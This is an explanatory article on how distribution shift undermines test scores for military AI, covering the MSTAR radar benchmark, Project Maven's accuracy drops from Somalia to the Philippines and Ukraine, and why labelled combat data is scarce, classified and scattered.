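# Representativeness of test data and distribution shift in military AI evaluation

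## How a test score is supposed to predict performance in the field

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find and identify vehicles in radar and drone imagery and to forecast where attacks will happen. Before a force relies on a model, testers run it on data with known answers and measure how often it is correct. They use the resulting score to predict how the model will perform in the field. This prediction can fail if the places, sensors, targets or enemies in the field differ from those in the test data. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. A test set is representative if its mix of conditions, targets and backgrounds matches the intended use, or if testers can reweight it to match.

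The problem affects both perception models and decision models. Perception models identify what a sensor has recorded, such as whether an image contains a tank and of which type. Most of the published evidence concerns automatic target recognition (ATR), which is software that finds and identifies military objects in sensor data. Decision models estimate how likely an attack is on a given road this week, or rank people or sites for an analyst's attention. Somebody could in principle check a perception model's output by walking up to the vehicle and looking, but a forecast can only be checked later, and it may never become clear whether a ranking of suspects was right.

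### From labelled examples to a score

A recognition model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its developers collect images and label each one, for example as "T-72 tank", "truck" or "no target". In training, a program runs the images through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A model with enough parameters can do well on its training images by memorising them. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and publish the model's score on this held-out test set.

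Let x stand for an input, such as an image, and y for its correct label. The distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. Statisticians call the average error over a sample the empirical risk, and the average error over the whole population the risk, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. A test score uses the empirical risk to estimate the risk. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but only for the population it was drawn from. Ten thousand more desert images will give a more precise estimate of performance in the desert but won't reduce the uncertainty about performance in a forest.

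Holding out images at random does not help here, because the training and test images share any flaws in the original collection. The same chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease. It would also have scored almost perfectly on a held-out portion of the same samples.

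Military test reports often give three rates. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the model reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports as targets. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Suppose 48 of the 120 images in a test set contain a tank. The model reports 36 of these tanks and raises false alarms on 9 of the other 72 images, so it is right about the remaining 63. Its detection rate is 36/48, or 75%, its false-alarm rate is 9/72, or 12.5%, and its accuracy is (36 + 63)/120, or 82.5%.

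"False-alarm rate" can also mean the number of false alarms per unit of area or time, as Dudgeon (1998) notes in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a report for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers often use this measure when a detector scans a whole landscape, because it is hard to count how many separate chances the detector had to be wrong. For models that name the type of vehicle, testers also draw up a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each type for each of the others.

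All of these figures are averages over the test set, so they depend on what is in it. Take a model that is right 90% of the time in desert and 40% of the time in forest. On a test set that is 80% desert, its accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

In a deployment that is 80% forest, it is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

The model's parameters and its two success rates have not changed, only the weights on those rates. If the testers had published the two rates separately, a planner with a map could have calculated the 50% in advance.

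Reweighting does not fix a small sample. If the test set held 100 images, only 20 came from forest, so the 40% is based on eight correct answers and has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty remains in the reweighted figure of 50%. If the test set held no forest images, reweighting is impossible. The forest in the test also has to resemble the forest in the deployment, or the 40% will not predict accuracy there.

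### Three kinds of shift

Researchers have used a confusing variety of names for the ways two distributions can differ. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize these names in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Three kinds of difference matter most.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y|x), the correct answer for any given input, stays the same. For example, moving from desert to forest changes how the images look, but the correct label for a picture of a T-72 under trees is still "T-72".

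Label shift is a change in P(y), the share of each class, while P(x|y), how each class looks, stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) treats "prior probability shift" and "prevalence shift" as synonyms. A tank might appear in every second image from a test range but in only one of several thousand from a border patrol. The detection and false-alarm rates stay the same under such a change, because testers compute each within a single class, but accuracy and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) do not.

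*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the distinction between covariate shift and label shift as subtle. Under label shift, the best reading of an ambiguous image also changes. Suppose a tank and a bush are equally likely to appear as the same smudge. If 60% of the images show tanks and the rest show bushes, the smudge has a 60% chance of being a tank. If only 5% show tanks, the chance is 5%. A model trained under the first condition will report far too many tanks under the second.

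Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, a building that was a headquarters last year may be a clinic today but look the same from above, and better image recognition will not reveal the change. Decision models are especially exposed to concept shift, since vehicle movements that preceded attacks one year may no longer predict them once an armed group has changed its methods. Acting on a model's output can also cause the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with loan repayment. Once the lender acts on this association, every applicant starts wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy.

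The distinction matters in practice because the remedies need different information. For covariate shift, analysts can start with unlabelled images from the new area. They train a second model to distinguish these from the old images. If the model does no better than guessing, it has found no difference between the two sets. If it succeeds, analysts can use its outputs to weight the old images so that those resembling the new area count for more.

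Under label shift, analysts can estimate how common targets are from the alarms alone. Suppose the model with the 75% detection rate and the 12.5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm on 20% of the images from a new area. If p is the share of those images that contain a target, then 0.75p + 0.125(1 − p) = 0.20, which gives p = 0.12. This method does not work if the targets also look different in the new area, because the 75% detection rate no longer holds.

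Concept shift has no comparable shortcut. When it happens suddenly, someone has to collect new labels. In the extreme case, where every label flips but the inputs stay the same, the change cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Any claim that a test score will hold in a new place therefore depends on an assumption about how it differs from the old one.

### Operating conditions

Target-recognition engineers used these ideas well before deep learning reached their field. They used the term "operating conditions" for the state of the sensor, target and environment when data is collected. Much of their work used synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from a moving platform and works day or night and through cloud. Radar images are very sensitive to these conditions. Dudgeon lists things that alter a vehicle's appearance, including its orientation, the position of its turret,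 open hatches, fuel drums, tow cables, toolboxes, camouflage nets and other vehicles parked close by. Backgrounds vary even more, and a radar's calibration can drift during a mission. Dudgeon also cautions that running an algorithm over large data sets may reveal little about situations those data sets lack.

In August 2003, the US Air Force Research Laboratory posted a test kit online, which Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*. They start from the observation that training data may not fully represent the operational problem, a difficulty they call fundamental to almost any trained classifier. In their kit, a detector first trains on 72 images of a single T-72 tank, all taken with the radar pointing down at 17 degrees, and 72 images of plain ground such as grass and forest canopy. It then goes through ten "missions" under other conditions.

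In the baseline mission, 40% of the images contain targets. The "target-rich" mission raises this to 60% and the "target-poor" mission lowers it to 30%, with the target and background sets unchanged, which amounts to label shift. The "hard clutter" mission keeps the 40% but introduces covariate shift by replacing a background of fence lines, tree lines and parking lots with small buildings and stray vehicles. Researchers can compare results across the missions to see which kind of shift hurts a detector more.

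Later work kept the vocabulary. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, added the algorithm's training as a fourth group of conditions. They also wanted a model of how often each condition occurs in the real world, which a tester needs to reweight a score. Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*, measured the "OC gap" between the conditions in training and those in testing.

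### MSTAR, the standard test

The best-known public data for this kind of work comes from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme, which the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded. A Sandia National Laboratories radar collected the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The radar worked in the X-band, at a wavelength of about three centimetres, and could resolve details about a foot across.

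Researchers mostly use ten vehicle types from the collection. Nine are Soviet designs: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun and the ZIL-131 truck. The tenth is a Caterpillar D7 bulldozer.

Ross and colleagues set out standard experiments on the public images in 1998. In the standard operating condition, the test is close to the training conditions. The model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the angle below the horizontal at which the radar views the target) and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees. The extended operating conditions deliberately make the test less like training. In the most common version, the model still trains at 17 degrees, but the test images of three of the vehicles come from 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Other versions test on different variants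 of the same vehicle, add artificial noise, hide part of the target or lower the resolution.

The programme's real goal was to work under the extended conditions, which Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, describe as a reflection of battlefield scenarios. They also argue that any method which compares new images with stored measurements is limited to the situations those measurements cover. MSTAR instead predicted a target's radar image from a model of the target, adjusted to the situation. A neural network trained only on measured images has no such model to adjust, so the argument applies fairly strongly to it.

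The easier test became the usual benchmark. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles results for the standard condition, in which accuracy rises from 90% for a 2001 method to 99.13% for a 2016 neural network and 99.95% for a 2025 method. Scores near 99% are now normal, so *LDSF* (2024), which presents a new recognition method, uses stricter protocols because the old ones can no longer separate good methods from better ones.

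The make-up of the test explains part of this success. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists about 3,700 training and 3,200 test images, but they show only 14 individual vehicles, and the same 14 appear in both sets. Eight of the ten vehicle types have only one vehicle each. The T-62 score therefore measures how well a system recognises one particular tank, serial number A51, from an angle two degrees lower than in training, with its fuel barrels fitted both times.

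The test images differ somewhat from the training images. Dudgeon points out that changing the viewing angle by a few degrees alters the speckle, the grainy pattern of bright and dark spots in a radar image, even where it hardly alters the geometry. A high score is therefore evidence that a model tolerates new speckle, but very little evidence that it would recognize another T-62 with different equipment on its hull. The model may also get some of its score from features of the ground around the vehicle.

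Published scores also need to be compared with care because versions of the tests differ. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test in the literature and more than 33 of the extended tests. The common extended tests tend to change one factor at a time, whereas in a new theatre of war, the angle, the ground and the vehicles can all change at once.

The MSTAR programme had its algorithms independently evaluated at regular intervals, and Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, treat that independence as critical. The public release provides no independent evaluation. Every researcher has the 15-degree images and their labels from the start, and can test successive versions of a model on them and publish the best.

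## From counterinsurgency footage to war between armies: the record of Project Maven

Project Maven, an American programme, provides the fullest public record of what happens when a force takes a working model to a different war, which a benchmark such as MSTAR cannot show. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video, because its drones were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Most of what outsiders know about Maven's accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist. Her book *Project Maven* (W. W. Norton, 2026) draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, and she has discussed its findings at length since it came out.

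The name "Maven" now covers both a set of detection models, which find and label objects in images, and Maven Smart System, a digital map built around software from the company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the map displays the detections alongside many other kinds of intelligence and helps staff match targets with weapons. The accuracy figures below are for the detection models, although much of the praise for Maven concerns the map.

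### Somalia

Maven's team started with Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because US forces were fighting there and drones were already flying overhead, Manson told The Wire China. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who approved the project, was thinking about a different war because he worried that China was catching up with American military technology. The data was unrepresentative of that war from the start.

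Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia for the first use of its models partly because a failure there would upset fewer people, and partly because one member knew a commander there. The first models were trained on civilian images, including wedding cakes and bridal veils. On military video they misidentified trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus, she said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026).

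In an early trial in December 2017, the team ran its software on video from a ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. A few days in, the software was identifying people, cars and types of building correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). After six updates in about eight days, the figure was around 80%. The models had trained on archived drone video from the Middle East, and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location was "just different enough" to cause trouble. His examples were more scrub, fewer buildings and animals that had not appeared in some of the videos.

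The article places this trial in the Middle East too. However, Manson places the first deployment in Somalia, and Maven's deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, said in C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018) that the first algorithm went to Africa Command. If all three accounts describe the same trial, the models had moved from one continent to another, which would explain the unfamiliar scenery.

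Floyd also described how the updates worked. When an analyst saw the model label a palm tree as a person, he or she pressed a button marked "train AI". The software saved the video frames around that moment and sent them out of the theatre to be relabelled. A developer then retrained the model and returned it, sometimes in less than a day. The 80% figure therefore describes a model that had already been retrained on its errors at that site. It may have been a fair guide to how the model would perform there the next day, but was a poor guide to its performance in another country. Floyd expected to need separate algorithms for different regions.

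*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in its early work in Somalia were wrong, a less flattering figure. Both figures can be true if they measure different things. Suppose a stretch of video shows 100 people, cars and buildings. The model correctly identifies 80 of them but also draws boxes around 120 rocks, bushes and shadows. It has identified 80% of the objects, but only 80 of its 200 detections, or 40%, are right. Neither source defines its figure precisely enough to show whether this happened.

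The model assessed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and it marked everything it could. Analysts soon stopped using it, until the team sent someone with experience of drone analysis to work beside them and tune it. Opinion began to change when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes during a live raid, before any human had. That was a real success, but one such detection doesn't rule out a very high rate of false alarms.

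### The Philippines and Ukraine

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, and according to Kraus the technology improved. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms eventually became good enough in conditions such as desert. When the military used them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower.

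These two changes need different remedies. The green background is covariate shift, which developers can address with pictures of familiar objects in the new surroundings. New kinds of object are harder to deal with, because the model could not identify them correctly if their class was missing from the training labels. The 30% figure combines the two problems.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Maven its first test in a conventional ground war, according to *NYT* (York, 2024), a summary of New York Times reporting. The models had trouble recognising tanks, or anything in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models also failed to distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so the Americans could not use the models for battle damage assessment, which means working out what a strike has destroyed.

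Some of the early trouble came from the network rather than the models. Manson said in KVCR's *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran* (2026) that the system often took eight seconds to load because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times on its way to the user, and that some of the data got lost. An operator who never receives a detection cannot easily tell whether the network or the model failed, so complaints from this period are a poor measure of how well either worked.

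To repair the models, the Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv. They sent these to their vendors, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and asked for better algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes this as retraining overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores "started to come back up" and that it took time. These accounts can both be right if each round of retraining was quick but the models needed many rounds. She gave no figure in either interview for how far the scores recovered.

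Retraining may not explain all of the recovery. The invasion began in winter, and the snow had gone by May, which would have raised even an unchanged model's scores. Snow remained a problem. York cites Bloomberg figures from two years later, in which Maven scored close to 60% on tanks and 30% in snowy conditions. A test on the same winter images before and after retraining would separate the two effects, but no such result is public.

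By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing what it called "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Each was a possible target, often with its elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The Americans avoided the word "target" because they did not want to appear to be fighting the war themselves. Kraus reports that with Maven's help the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Manson told KVCR that the Ukrainians once hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans had identified it.

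This is good evidence that the whole system was useful, but much weaker evidence about the detection models, because people checked the points before passing them on and the map drew on many other sources. A count of good leads also leaves out the false alarms that analysts discarded and the vehicles that nobody found. The same limits apply to the figure of more than 1,000 targets that the United States struck with the help of Maven Smart System in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, which measures how fast the force could work and not how often the models' detections were correct.

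Still, a model with a low detection rate can be useful. CSIS quotes an estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. In an area that no analyst would otherwise have examined, a model that finds 30% of the tanks helps, provided its false alarms do not use up the analysts' time. But it misses the other 70%, so the danger is that analysts will take a lack of detections to mean that no tanks are there.

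### What changed between the two kinds of war

Insurgents mostly move in small numbers, on foot or in ordinary vehicles, and the early Maven models were built to find people, cars and buildings. Armies use many types of specialised equipment, and the differences between them matter. Manson told KVCR that some objects looked like ordinary trucks in the Ukrainians' information, but the Americans could identify them as mobile missile launchers. If a test set labels both trucks and launchers as "vehicle", a model that confuses them will still be scored as correct.

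Maven's models also had little training on destroyed equipment. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* quotes an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image work. He said that the agency had not typically trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, and that it used the war in Ukraine to improve them. This supports Manson's account of the missing turrets. How serious the gap is depends on the task, because a historian counting tanks may want to include a burnt-out T-72, while a gunner who fires at one wastes a shell. As a battle leaves more wrecks on the ground, a model that cannot tell them from working tanks will direct the gunner to more of them, even if it still finds working tanks as well as it did on the first day.

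Armies also concentrate their equipment. Most of the vehicles a detector marks will be military on a road packed with Russian armour, but civilian on an ordinary road in Somalia. This is label shift, and it makes the detector look better on the packed road, where even a crude model that reports every large vehicle would be right most of the time.

The column outside Kyiv was also convenient, because it gave the Americans many Russian vehicles lined up on a road and visible from space. But it was an unrepresentative sample, since soldiers who expect an attack spread their vehicles out, park them under trees and cover them with nets. A model retrained on images of the column would have few examples of vehicles hidden this way, and a test set held out from the same images would not show whether the model could detect them. The Americans have not disclosed how much imagery of dispersed vehicles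 they added later.

Finally, Maven began training models on satellite photographs in 2020 because, according to Kraus, an enemy is less likely to shoot down or jam a satellite than a drone. American drones could circle for hours over Somalia and Afghanistan because nobody there could reliably shoot them down, but American forces cannot count on that against an army with air defences and jammers. A drone's video gives a model hundreds of chances to detect the same car, often from several sides, while a satellite photograph gives it one, from high above. A model that finds a car in 30% of video frames may well find it eventually, but one that finds 30% of the cars in a photograph has missed the rest until the next satellite passes over. The scores from Somalia and Ukraine are therefore hard to compare, even if both are called accuracy.

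All of this changed at roughly the same time, along with the weather and the network. The ranges for the Philippines and Ukraine also overlap, so there is no basis for saying which move was harder. To measure how much each change contributed, testers would have to vary one at a time, for example by showing the model intact tanks in summer, then intact tanks in snow, then wrecked tanks in summer.

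### Collecting Chinese ships in advance

The Americans collected the images they needed for Ukraine after the war there had started, but they have tried to collect them in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 they began a large effort to gather images of Chinese vessels and train detection models on them. Last year they showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told Bateman that it could do so "sometimes", and she told The Wire China that accuracy was not where anyone would want it, despite an enormous amount of data.

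One reason is that the military wanted to put the models on drones, including small unmanned boats, some of which have only one camera. A drop of sea spray on the lens can make the model lose track of the ship it is following. Pictures taken through wet lenses might help, as might a second camera, but more pictures of destroyers taken through clean lenses will not. To measure how well a model will work on such a boat, a test set needs video shot from a boat, low on the water and in bad weather.

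Manson told Hendrix that Maven's algorithms were difficult to install on commercial manufacturers' drone boats, and that the manufacturers thought their own software was good enough. As she understands it, they trained that software on much less data. It is therefore uncertain which model would be used at sea, and a good score for the Maven model would not show that a manufacturer's model works well.

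Some in the military are prepared to accept lower accuracy at sea. They argue that if the US declared a stretch of ocean a war zone and gave commercial ships time to leave, most of the remaining ships would be hostile, and a missile that missed would hit water. They are making an assumption about the mix of ships in the area, which testers could examine. A model that detects ships but can't reliably tell one type from another might do well if only hostile ships remained, but it would be dangerous if a ferry had stayed behind or American ships were present.

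### How far to trust the figures

The figures for the Philippines and Ukraine come from one journalist, who got them from people she interviewed. She repeats the story in several interviews, but these are not independent evidence. Kraus finds her tone neutral but raises the possibility that insiders sometimes gave her a curated view. Outsiders have little to check her account against, since the programme's budget is classified and the Pentagon has for years been able to refuse freedom-of-information requests about it. The on-record accounts also disagree in places. Government Executive reported that the first models trained on thousands of hours of archived video, whereas Manson says the old footage was unusable.

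The general pattern has better support than the numbers. Shanahan and Floyd both said publicly, years before the book, that models trained in one place made mistakes in another, even though both had an interest in making the programme look good. The official who admitted the gap in training on wrecks also worked on Maven. Manson's figures would have to contain a large error for the drops in performance in the Philippines and Ukraine to be unimportant.

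The exact percentages are much weaker evidence. No test set has been published, so outsiders cannot tell which objects the testers counted, how many there were or how they chose them. If a score of 30% means nine vehicles out of 30, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 48%. If it means 900 out of 3,000, the interval is 28% to 32%. The score also depends on the model's confidence threshold. Floyd described a slider that lets operators set the minimum confidence for the detections they see. One operator might set it at 80%, and another might lower it to 20% to catch things the human eye would miss. The same model will then show the second operator more real targets and more false ones.

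Maven's testers also lacked a human baseline at first. Without a measure of how trained analysts performed on the same images, they struggled to say whether the algorithms were better or worse than people. A low score is also hard to interpret without that comparison. Suppose a model finds 30% of the tanks in a set of winter photographs. If analysts find 90%, the information is in the pictures and the model is missing it, so retraining should help. If analysts find only 35%, the pictures are probably the problem, and the money would be better spent on another sensor.

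## Why labelled combat data is scarce, secret and scattered

By 2022 American forces had been recording video over war zones for two decades, but they had to collect new images of Russian tanks for Maven. The old video mostly showed other enemies. Armed forces also lose a lot of relevant footage after recording it, before it can reach a test set.

### From the sensor to the test set

Combat footage can be labelled only if someone saves it. A drone can send live video to its operator without anyone recording it, and a unit short of storage may record over earlier flights. According to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), Russian forces found it hard to save much of their drone footage because they had relied heavily on Western servers. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the outlet that Russia now has to build its own cloud storage or get it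 from a partner. In the United States, the Department of the Air Force (2026) lists a lack of enforcement of its data-retention policy among its weaknesses, so recordings may be lost there even when storage is plentiful.

A recording also has to be in a format that the recipient's computer can read. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees about 50 Air Force programmes for command and communications, named incompatible data formats as one of his toughest problems. Some formats belong to contractors, so a force may need a company's software or permission to use video that its own aircraft recorded.

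Testers also need to know when, where and from what angle each picture was taken, or they cannot separate winter pictures from summer ones. The Air Force admits that poor tagging and cataloguing have made most of its data impossible to find or use. The admission is about its data as a whole, not just imagery, but a tester looking for pictures of tanks in snow depends on the same tags and catalogues.

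Footage listed in a catalogue may still belong to someone else. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes the US Army's data as divided into "fiefdoms" with no common standards. A tester in one service may not know that another service has filmed the right vehicle, and that service gains little by sharing the footage.

Finally, combat data has to be labelled. A developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that properly cleaned and labelled data was in short supply, though raw data was not necessarily the problem. He ranked preparing such data alongside training the model as the most expensive and slowest part of the work.

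These losses multiply. If half the footage got through each of six stages, less than 2% would reach the test set. The losses are also not random, because footage from a cooperative unit with good storage and an unclassified camera is much more likely to get through.

### Three different shortages

A shortage of combat data can mean that testers lack images of the enemy's equipment, images taken under combat conditions, or images that the developers have never seen. Having more images of one kind does not make up for a lack of another.

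The United States has plenty of footage from real operations. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says "no other military can replicate" its two decades of operational data. But this data comes mostly from wars against insurgents, so it contains few Chinese destroyers or Russian air-defence vehicles in use. Footage of a captured vehicle on a test range shows the right equipment, but nobody is hiding it, shooting from it or jamming the drone overhead.

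A force can have both kinds of image and still be unable to run a fair test, because rare images are also the most valuable ones for training. If a programme has 40 images of a new missile launcher and holds back 20 for testing, it halves its training material. Even then, a detection rate of 75% measured on 20 images has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. The programme's managers will be tempted to train on all 40, which would probably produce a better model but leave no unseen images of the launcher to measure the improvement.

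### What classification does to a test

Classified data generally has to stay on systems approved for its level of secrecy, so a company that builds its model on an unclassified commercial cloud cannot bring in a secret image of an enemy radar. The force can instead move the finished model onto a secret system and test it there, but then developers without clearance cannot look at the pictures the model got wrong. They may not even learn its score, since a table of the vehicles a sensor fails to recognise would be useful to the enemy. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that classification and proprietary formats make it hard to get all the data and tools into one place for development.

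The shortage of labelled combat data harms testing more than training. A model trained on civilian photographs, simulations or older vehicles may still work on the real target. Developers can try several of these substitutes, but they need real images to find out which helps most. A model's performance on substitutes doesn't establish how well it will perform on the enemy's equipment, which is what the test is meant to measure.

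Images of enemy equipment often come from intelligence agencies, which have their own rules. The Air Force's data strategy applies to secret and top-secret data but not to the intelligence community's production data, which the Director of National Intelligence governs. A tester with the right clearance may therefore still need another organisation's consent.

Declassification also changes the sample. Officials tend to release older images or images from less sensitive sensors, so an unclassified test set may omit the newest equipment and the best cameras. A good score on that set may not hold for images that remain classified.

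### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has tried for years to bring its data together, mainly through Advana, a platform run by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to Defense One (2025), the office planned to separate the urgent, often classified data that combat units need from slower business records, while keeping the two connected. It also announced a ten-year, $15 billion contract for AI work. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that many senior staff, including people working on Advana, then left in early 2025, and that in July the Pentagon disclosed it had cancelled the draft solicitation for the contract.

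On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military services and other components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data. The CDAO can now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses a request must justify the refusal within seven days. Hegseth said in a speech that too much data was "stranded" in separate programmes and called data hoarding a national security risk (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). The Department of War's memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) turned part of Advana into a War Data Platform that is supposed to give developers standardised access.

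The seven-day rule is probably the most useful part for testers, because an office that could once ignore a request now has to defend its refusal to a senior official. It is less useful to developers without clearance. A Pentagon memo had already required the catalogues in May 2021.

The results so far are modest. In April 2026, more than two months after the catalogues were due, the Air Force wrote that it still lacked a self-service catalogue for its own data. In May, the DoW Inspector General (2026) found that the CDAO had no checks to ensure that Advana received accurate and complete data from the systems feeding it. Advana grew out of the effort to audit the Pentagon's accounts, so this is not direct evidence about drone video, but it does show that connecting two databases does not guarantee that all the data arrives. It is unclear whether testers have more combat imagery than they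 did in 2024.

The January memo also lists test and evaluation, along with obstacles to data sharing, among the "blockers" to be eliminated. It creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The policy could therefore make test data easier to get while also making it easier to skip testing. Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is the greater risk and that feedback from units in the field will expose faults within days. Field feedback catches errors that operators notice, such as a palm tree labelled as a person, but it is much worse at revealing tanks that the model failed to detect and the operator did not see.

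### Ukraine's archives

Ukraine has done much more to turn combat footage into usable data. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a nonprofit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of footage by December 2024. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine has over 9,000 drones in the air, producing many terabytes of footage a day.

Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training AI models, holds 5 million labelled frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, the army's battle-management system, and they show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. At one frame per second, 5 million frames would cover about 1,400 hours, less than a thousandth of OCHI's archive. The two collections are separate, but the comparison gives a rough idea of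 how much footage is unlabelled.

A government resolution of March 2026 sets the terms of access, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*. Companies apply to the ministry, which checks them for sanctions and links to Russia and decides within 30 days. Ukrainian firms pay nothing. Foreign defence ministries can join under a treaty or an access agreement. Nobody may copy or extract the footage. Developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place, as an official explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

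Britain became the first foreign government to get access, under an agreement signed in August 2026. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a month later Britain's defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses. The Ukrainians anonymise the data and release it after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Because of the delay, a British company's test set will always lag somewhat behind conditions at the front.

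The platform would suit independent testing very well, because the ministry could withhold some footage from all developers and score every model on it. The resolution allows testing and quality assessment as well as training, but Asters mentions no reserved test set. If developers make their own, the reliability of their scores depends heavily on how they divide the data. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister at the time of the launch, described the data as millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Suppose 5 million frames come from 50,000 flights, or 100 frames each, and a developer holds back a random 10% of the frames. The chance that a given flight contributes nothing to the test set is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Practically every flight would appear in both training and testing, so the model would be scored on the same tank in the same field that it had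 trained on. Holding back whole flights avoids this, and holding back whole months or sectors of the front makes the test harder still.

In August 2026 the ministry said that a detector trained on the Avengers data finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It gave no false-alarm rate and did not explain how it counted the targets the detector missed. If analysts counted them by watching the same video, the figure leaves out every vehicle that was hidden from the analysts too. The ministry had already reported about 70% in 2025, as UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do* notes, so the 2026 figure may be the old one repeated.

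Private companies are also selling Ukrainian footage. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels imagery for the US government, including for Maven, announced a collection drawn from more than 500,000 hours of drone video. DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026) reports that the company has labelled and validated the footage and offers it to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, did not disclose where the footage came from. A buyer who does not know which units recorded it, when, and with which cameras cannot tell what conditions a model's score on it represents.

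### What the footage represents

Kant said that the Ukrainian footage offers "every weather condition, every terrain type". The claim about weather is reasonable, since the war has lasted through several winters and summers, but the one about terrain is wrong. The front is about 1,200 kilometres long, according to *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), but it has no jungle, desert or high mountains. The enemy is Russia, with its own vehicles and habits of concealment. Much of the video comes from small drones with ordinary or thermal cameras, which fly lower than large surveillance aircraft and far lower than satellites.

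This is probably the best test material in existence for a drone maker that expects its drones to be used against Russian forces in eastern Europe. It would be a poor guide to how well a model recognises ships in a war over Taiwan, though it might still show whether the model handles thermal images or a shaking camera.

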